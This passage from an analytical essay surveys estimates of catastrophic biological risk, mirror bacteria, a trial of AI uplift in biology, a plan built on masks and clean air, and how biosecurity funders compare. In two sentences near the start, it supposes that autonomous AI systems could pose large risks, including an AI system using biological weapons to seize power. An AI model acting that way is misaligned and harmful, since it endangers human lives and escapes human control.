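Snyder-Beattie warns against taking these numbers literally and says they rest largely on intuition. They also exclude the risk from AI systems acting on their own, which he thinks might outweigh everything in the table. He expects over 80% of the risk from state programs to come from accidental or unauthorized release, because such programs have had many accidents and he thinks a deliberate attack is about as unlikely as intentional use of nuclear weapons.

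The large share assigned to non-state actors rests mostly on a forecast about technology. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, jefftk notes that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five people, but argues that a future one could kill everyone. Snyder-Beattie likewise thinks terrorists have mainly lacked the means. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes two critics of this emphasis, Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the U.S. Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist. They argue that the field concentrates too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and organized groups.

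Snyder-Beattie has also become more doubtful that a disease could kill everyone directly. He now thinks, without much confidence, that most existential biological risk is indirect. A pandemic might kill so many people that the survivors could never rebuild industry, or an AI system might use biological weapons to seize power. If he is right, the probability depends heavily on how societies recover from disaster and how advanced AI systems behave, and biologists have no special knowledge of either. It is unclear whether his 1% to 3% estimate includes AI takeover.

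### Mirror bacteria

Some dangers, such as mirror bacteria, would not appear in any historical record. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and all known life uses the same form of the most important ones. Some scientists hoped to build bacteria from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognize these bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and perhaps plants, and persist in soil and dust. People could catch the infection from their surroundings, so avoiding one another would not be enough to protect them.

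In the interview, Snyder-Beattie said there was probably more than a 10% chance that releasing mirror bacteria would be catastrophic, but he would not go above 80%. Nobody has made them, and he cited an estimate that making them would cost around $500 million. By comparison, Aum Shinrikyo spent about $3 million a year on chemical and biological weapons.

He had previously put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria alone at 1% to 2%. Nearly all the scientists in the field then agreed not to build them, and he thought this had reduced the risk by a factor of two to four, to perhaps 0.25%. That is the low end of the range his figures imply, which runs up to 1%. Later, in 2026, the World Health Organization and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published short explanations of the danger, according to GCBR Organization Updates.

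Mirror bacteria are good evidence that a list of known threats can miss a very serious one. They are weaker evidence for any particular estimate of the total risk, because nobody can count the threats the list is missing.

### Forecasters with lower estimates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, and 80 experts, of whom 14 specialized in biological risk. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports these median estimates for the period to 2100:

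| Outcome | Superforecasters, natural | Superforecasters, engineered | Biorisk experts, natural | Biorisk experts, engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies within five years | 3.6% | 4% | 8.1% | 10.3% |
| At least 10% dies within five years | 1% | 0.8% | 0.85% | 3% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts' 1% estimate for extinction from an engineered pathogen is close to Snyder-Beattie's range, but the superforecasters' estimate is a hundred times lower. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is to lead to extinction. The experts' estimate for an engineered pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity is only about four times the superforecasters'. But the experts' medians in the last two rows imply that about one such catastrophe in three would lead to extinction, compared with one in 80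 for the superforecasters.

The superforecasters also disagree with Snyder-Beattie about causes. He thinks the main risk of a biological catastrophe that kills more than 100 million people comes from technology, though he is less confident of this than he is about extinction. The superforecasters consider a natural pathogen slightly more likely than an engineered one to kill a tenth of humanity.

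Neither group's forecasts deserve much trust. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey on the two worst outcomes, and the organizers had deliberately recruited some people with an interest in existential risk. The experts' median forecast was also that no biological weapons attack would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, which is hard to reconcile with a 3% chance of something vastly worse by 2100. The superforecasters' skill may not carry over to questions about the distant future.

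Counting only people alive now, a 1% to 3% chance of losing eight billion lives over 80 years is equivalent to one to three million deaths a year, about as many as the Center for Global Development expects from natural respiratory epidemics. The superforecasters' 0.01% is equivalent to about 10,000 deaths a year. Even with the superforecasters' figures, the 2017 formula gives a cost of only about $16 per life-year if future generations count in full. With discounting, the cost rises to between $100,000 and $170,000 per life-year, far above the cost of preventing ordinary pandemics.

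### Why attacks are rare, and whether AI changes that

Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. They told her that biological weapons are rare because they are hard to make and work poorly as weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and vaccinating one's own side would reveal the plan. Guns, bombs and cyberattacks suit almost any practical aim better. AI makes those easier too, so Olvera doubts that it has yet changed which weapon an attacker would choose.

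This explains the behavior of people with practical aims, but it is less reassuring about someone who wants to kill indiscriminately. States don't always follow this logic either. The Soviet Union invested heavily in smallpox weapons despite the danger to its own population, and Snyder-Beattie suspects that its weapons program had developed bureaucratic interests of its own.

Experts also disagree widely about how many people have the ability. Olvera consulted two specialists. One estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 people in American universities could misuse viral genomes, and the other estimated 40 to 70. Righetti's 89,000 is a broader count, but such a large disagreement between specialists suggests that even his wide range may be too narrow.

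*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes a trial that directly tested whether AI helps novices with tasks related to building a virus. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, worked on these tasks for eight weeks. The researchers randomly gave some of them only the internet and others both the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 6.6% of the internet-only group completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group with AI. The groups were about equal in size, so these percentages amount to five people and four.

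So few successes can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but they are evidence against the large benefit that many people expected. Parry and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the results, and the median forecast for the AI group was 27%. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. A major outbreak meant one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

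The trial used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts how more capable models would affect the risk of an epidemic. Their median estimate for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several milestones, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Parry and colleagues' forecasters reacted less strongly to a hypothetical repeat of the trial. Their median estimate would be 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

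## What the program funds, compared with other funders

Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that most of the program's money goes to prevention. The program funds work on screening DNA orders, so that companies don't unknowingly supply part of a dangerous organism, and on safeguards that stop AI models from helping attackers. It also supports scientists working out how to keep mirror bacteria out of reach. A funder worried only about natural outbreaks would have little reason to pay for any of this. Snyder-Beattie's backup plan in case prevention fails also differs from ordinary pandemic preparedness, mainly because it relies on masks and clean air before vaccines.

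### The four pillars

Snyder-Beattie made the plan public in 2025. Its four parts are personal protective equipment (PPE), buildings that keep pathogens out or kill them ("biohardening"), early detection, and medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostics). The first three are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until the medical countermeasures are ready.

One common way to prepare for outbreaks is to list the pathogens most likely to cause them, then develop vaccines and drugs against each. Snyder-Beattie considers this a good approach to natural threats, but he thinks it fails against a determined adversary. Nobody can be sure the list is complete, as mirror bacteria showed. An attacker can also alter a listed pathogen to resist stockpiled medicine, as Soviet weapons scientists did with plague. Defense is also more expensive than attack. The United States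 spent over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after 2001, and Snyder-Beattie estimates that defending against such a weapon with vaccines costs at least 1,000 times more than making it.

He therefore wants pathogen-agnostic defenses, which work without anyone knowing which organism is coming. Any pathogen has to enter a body to do harm, and a good filter stops particles whatever they carry. He concedes that an attacker would probably beat a defender in a contest over one person in a sealed box, but people live apart from one another, and a defender can put barriers between them.

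This reasoning is most convincing for masks and filters. Detection relies on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. To make the task manageable, technicians first remove much of the bacterial material, so the method is not yet fully pathogen-agnostic. Medicine is even further from working against any pathogen. Researchers have tried for forty years to make an HIV vaccine, and Snyder-Beattie expects that most countermeasures to an engineered pathogen could not be developed until it had been identified.

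### What masks and early warning could achieve

The plan's preferred mask is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters. A typical one lets through about 1% of particles, which gives it a protection factor of 100. If it also filters exhaled air, and both an infected person and a healthy one wear it, the fraction of particles that gets from one to the other is

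0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or a 10,000-fold reduction. Snyder-Beattie believes that not even measles would spread through that.

The 10,000-fold reduction assumes nearly perfect use. Suppose two people share a room for an eight-hour shift and both take their masks off for the same five minutes. Those five minutes are about 1% of the shift, but roughly 100 times as many particles get through during them as during the rest. The overall reduction falls to about 95-fold. People have to eat, drink and sleep, so the masks depend heavily on the second pillar, safe places to take them off.

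For detection, the plan's goal is to recognize a new pathogen by the time 0.1% of people have caught it. If infections double every three days, the time from there until everyone is infected is

3 × log₂(1 / 0.001) ≈ 30 days

and half the population is infected after 27 days. Real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, so the true margin would be somewhat longer. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which the program funds, looks for new pathogens in wastewater from more than 20 places in the United States. In August 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected it to be able to detect a pathogen at about 1% by the end of that year, which he called "not very good". On the same assumptions, that leaves 20 days instead of 30.

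Those extra ten days are expensive because finding something ten times rarer takes about ten times as much sequencing. The same improvement would give more warning of a slow, hidden infection: 100 extra days if cases doubled every month. Snyder-Beattie's example is HIV, which spread for decades before anyone discovered it. For a fast outbreak with obvious symptoms, he expects ordinary hospital surveillance to work better.

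Thirty days is also much less than the time a vaccine takes. The mainstream goal for speed is the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) tracks progress toward it. Snyder-Beattie supports the mission but points out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about 80% of China's population in six weeks. Even if the mission succeeded completely, people would need other protection in the meantime.

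### The targets for 2027

Snyder-Beattie thought the first three pillars might provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for under $1 billion.

| Pillar | Target | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Most of the world's critical workers can get a respirator within 24 hours; for the United States, a stockpile of 30 million by the end of 2027 | Under $500 million for the United States |
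| Biohardening | Instructions that let ordinary people retrofit a building within two weeks, cutting pathogens 1,000- to 100,000-fold | $5–10 million a year |
| Detection | Recognition of any new pathogen a month before most people are infected | Under $100 million a year |
| Medical countermeasures | No target for 2027 | – |

At around $50 each, 30 million respirators would cost $1.5 billion, so keeping the budget under $500 million requires a price below $17. Snyder-Beattie was reasonably confident of getting the price down to $10. At that price, a respirator that lasts 20 years in storage costs 50 cents a year.

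Biohardening is less developed. In sealed rooms, disinfectant vapors have reduced airborne pathogens by up to 10,000-fold, but Snyder-Beattie expects only about 30-fold in a real building, where air moves in and out. To reach 1,000-fold, people would have to add filters and fans, perhaps improvised from home insulation and furnace blowers. When he gave the interview, nobody was working on this full-time, and he said it still needed to be tested.

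Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals, which closed on May 11, is the best evidence of what has changed since. The program now funds ProEquip, which is working on respirator stockpiles for critical infrastructure workers. But the team was still looking for people to interest philanthropists in national stockpiles and lobby governments for them, which suggests that the 30 million respirators remained mostly a goal. For buildings, it wanted the basic experiments needed before anyone can write reliable instructions, such as testing whether household textiles can replace filters.

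The bigger change is that Coefficient Giving listed the other two pillars, pathogen-agnostic detection and medical countermeasures, as "outside our core priorities" and warned applicants that it was much less likely to fund them. The detection target is due in little more than a year. Coefficient Giving also put germicidal ultraviolet light outside its core priorities, although Snyder-Beattie's *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* includes it among the cheap measures that could remove most existential biological risk. The program still supports existing grantees in these areas, but its core priorities for new grants are the remaining two pillars, masks and clean air, along with prevention, policy work and bringing people into the field.

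Governments could buy the masks themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes that the U.S. Strategic National Stockpile start holding them. In August 2025, Snyder-Beattie knew of only one large order, from the Department of Defense.

A rough calculation shows how much extinction risk such a stockpile would have to remove to match the $1,100 per life-year for preventing ordinary pandemics. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Snyder-Beattie, guessed that the world has a billion essential workers, so equipping them at $10 each would cost $10 billion every 20 years. Over a century, that comes to about $16 billion after discounting at 5%. The stockpile would have to remove only 0.4% of the risk if that risk is 2%, as in the 2008 survey, but about 70% if it is 0.01%, as the superforecasters estimated.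 The calculation leaves out distribution costs and any lives the masks would save in smaller pandemics.

### Whether people would wear the masks

Wiblin objected that people had good masks during COVID-19 and the disease spread anyway. Snyder-Beattie replied that there weren't enough good masks, and that COVID-19 killed millions but wasn't deadly enough to make people do whatever was needed to stop it. He pointed out that countries such as South Korea contained SARS, a related disease that was roughly ten times as deadly. He thinks people facing near-certain death would wear their masks carefully.

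That is plausible, but SARS is weak evidence for it. People with SARS mostly spread it after they became ill, so health workers could find and isolate them far more easily than people with COVID-19. The argument also assumes that people know they are in danger. In a slow epidemic without symptoms, they would have no reason to wear a mask until the epidemic was detected, and detection is one of the areas to which the program now gives lower priority.

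If Snyder-Beattie is right that people comply more when they are more afraid, the masks will do least to stop the most likely pandemics. The Center for Global Development estimates even odds of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within 25 years, and he says people don't take that kind of disease seriously enough. A stockpile would still help, because someone who wears a well-fitting respirator gets most of the 100-fold protection even if nobody else wears one. This matters to nurses and people with weak immune systems. But healthcare workers dislike these masks because they look frightening and muffle speech, and the 10,000-fold reduction that might stop transmission requires nearly everyone to wear one.

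Air filters work whether or not the people in the room are worried. *Everyday Clean Air* (jefftk, 2025) argues that the way to have clean air in an emergency is to have it every day, just as cities always treat drinking water, not only during cholera outbreaks. Jeff Kaufman wrote the piece, and the program has funded his work on early warning. Routine air cleaning would also reduce colds and flu, so ordinary public health could justify much of the cost.

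### The grants

By mid-2026 the program had made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, according to Coefficient Giving. That averages a little under $2 million per grant, and about $24 million a year since the work began in 2015. The team expected to give more than $100 million in 2026 alone, and Coefficient Giving told applicants when announcing a call for applications that the team wanted to "spend more and spend faster". The reason was AI, which the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* may soon become transformative, before the world is ready.

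The early grants were less specialized. After the $16 million for Johns Hopkins in January 2017, Open Philanthropy made grants to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in October 2017 and July 2018. NTI says these were to improve biosecurity and to develop a Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The index measures ordinary preparedness, and a government can use it to decide how to spend its health budget without considering the risk of extinction.

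The next grant to NTI, $1.9 million over three years, was specifically for work on catastrophic biological risks. It paid for projects that Yassif, the program's former officer, joined NTI to carry out, including work to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Later, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.4 million over three years to SecureBio for research on reducing the risks of advanced biotechnology, and another $340,000 for Kaufman's early-warning project there.

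### What other funders buy

When Open Philanthropy first looked at the field in 2013, it had little private funding. Coefficient Giving recorded that the Sloan Foundation had spent $44 million on biosecurity between 2000 and 2010 and then stopped. Part of that paid for engineers to improve air filtration in large buildings, work close to the plan's second pillar, a decade or more before the plan existed. The Skoll Global Threats Fund, the only foundation known to have a dedicated program in 2013, had spent about $1.5 million in 2011. It also joined the Gates and Rockefeller foundations in funding regional networks that share information about outbreaks.

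The U.S. government's civilian biosecurity budget in 2012 was about $5.6 billion, over twenty times what the program has given in its whole history. But less than 10% of that, $478 million, went to programs concerned only with biosecurity. The rest went to programs that also served other purposes, such as general medical research and disaster preparedness. Compared with the $478 million, $100 million a year is substantial.

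Large international funders mostly pay for vaccines and public health capacity. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccine development for epidemic diseases. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research, helped found it. The Pandemic Fund, based at the World Bank, helps poorer countries pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers.

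| Funder | Main purpose | Scale | Typical purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | Worst-case events, especially human-made ones | Over $260 million in total; over $100 million planned for 2026 | Respirators, clean-air research, DNA screening, AI safeguards |
| U.S. government | Civilian biodefense and general preparedness | $5.6 billion in 2012 | Research, public health preparedness, medical stockpiles |
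| CEPI | Epidemic diseases | Billions of dollars raised, mostly from governments | Vaccine development |
| Pandemic Fund | Outbreaks in poorer countries | Billions of dollars raised, mostly from governments | Surveillance, laboratories, staff |
| Sloan Foundation | Bioterrorism | $44 million, 2000–2010 | Research and policy work, building filtration |
| Skoll Global Threats Fund | Pandemics | About $1.5 million in 2011 | Surveillance networks |

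Christian Ruhl's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* makes the fullest argument that this pattern leaves a gap. It is a guide for donors published by Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Using funding data and interviews, Ruhl argues that governments and traditional philanthropists spend billions on health security but give the most dangerous threats less attention than their importance warrants. Officials he interviewed in 2023 said that COVID-19 had made this worse. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, told Founders Pledge that policymakers had "pandemic fatigue" and were tired of funding the subject. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors, had also removed millions of dollars from the field.

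Ruhl has since joined the program's staff, and Snyder-Beattie was one of two outside reviewers of the guide. Another interviewee, Tom Inglesby, directs the Johns Hopkins center that received the $16 million. The main outside case for the program's priorities is therefore not independent of the program. These ties don't make the analysis wrong, and the 2012 budget figures support the same conclusion. But low spending shows only that a problem is neglected, not that another dollar would do much about it.

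General spending can help with the worst cases even when it isn't labeled for them. The respirator that Snyder-Beattie brought to his interview came out of research funded by BARDA, a U.S. agency better known for supporting vaccines and drugs. Work on the worst cases can also help with ordinary diseases. While looking for unknown threats, the Nucleic Acid Observatory found that influenza C, which doctors rarely test for, was about as common as influenza A in one Missouri city.

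New funders are entering the field where AI and biology meet. On October 24, 2026, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the companies' share is largely computing, access to their models and technical support, so it isn't comparable to a cash grant. The lab will start with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments, the two pillars that the program has made secondary. Both are useful against natural outbreaks.

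The Hewlett Foundation has made a smaller grant closer to the program's own interests. In September 2026 it gave $3.4 million to study whether AI models' scores on biology tests predict what people can do with the models' help, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). About 150 students will write or correct laboratory protocols using either an AI model or a web search. A contractor will then test the protocols with harmless organisms, without knowing which group each came from.

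### Present-day disease at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving doesn't apply the worst-case focus to all its health spending. Separate funds handle diseases that are killing people now. It directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In August 2026 it made its largest grant ever, $276 million with GiveWell, for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. That is about as much as the biosecurity program had given in total by the middle of that year. Coefficient Giving has also started a $165 million fund to help poorer countries' health systems cope with cuts in foreign aid, and a fund for vaccines against Strep A, a bacterium that kills more than 600,000 people a year.

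Coefficient Giving sometimes buys shares in biosecurity and AI companies to support their work. To avoid having a financial interest in companies affected by its policy work, it will now donate any such shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for malaria nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026).

Coefficient Giving funds work on both current diseases and threats to civilization, but the next ordinary pandemic is neither, which makes it easier to overlook. Better health systems, cleaner air and stockpiled respirators would all help in such a pandemic, but Coefficient Giving has to justify those grants mainly on other grounds. Governments and funders such as CEPI are now largely responsible for surveillance for new influenza strains and faster production of flu vaccines, both of which were on the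 organization's list of ideas in 2013.
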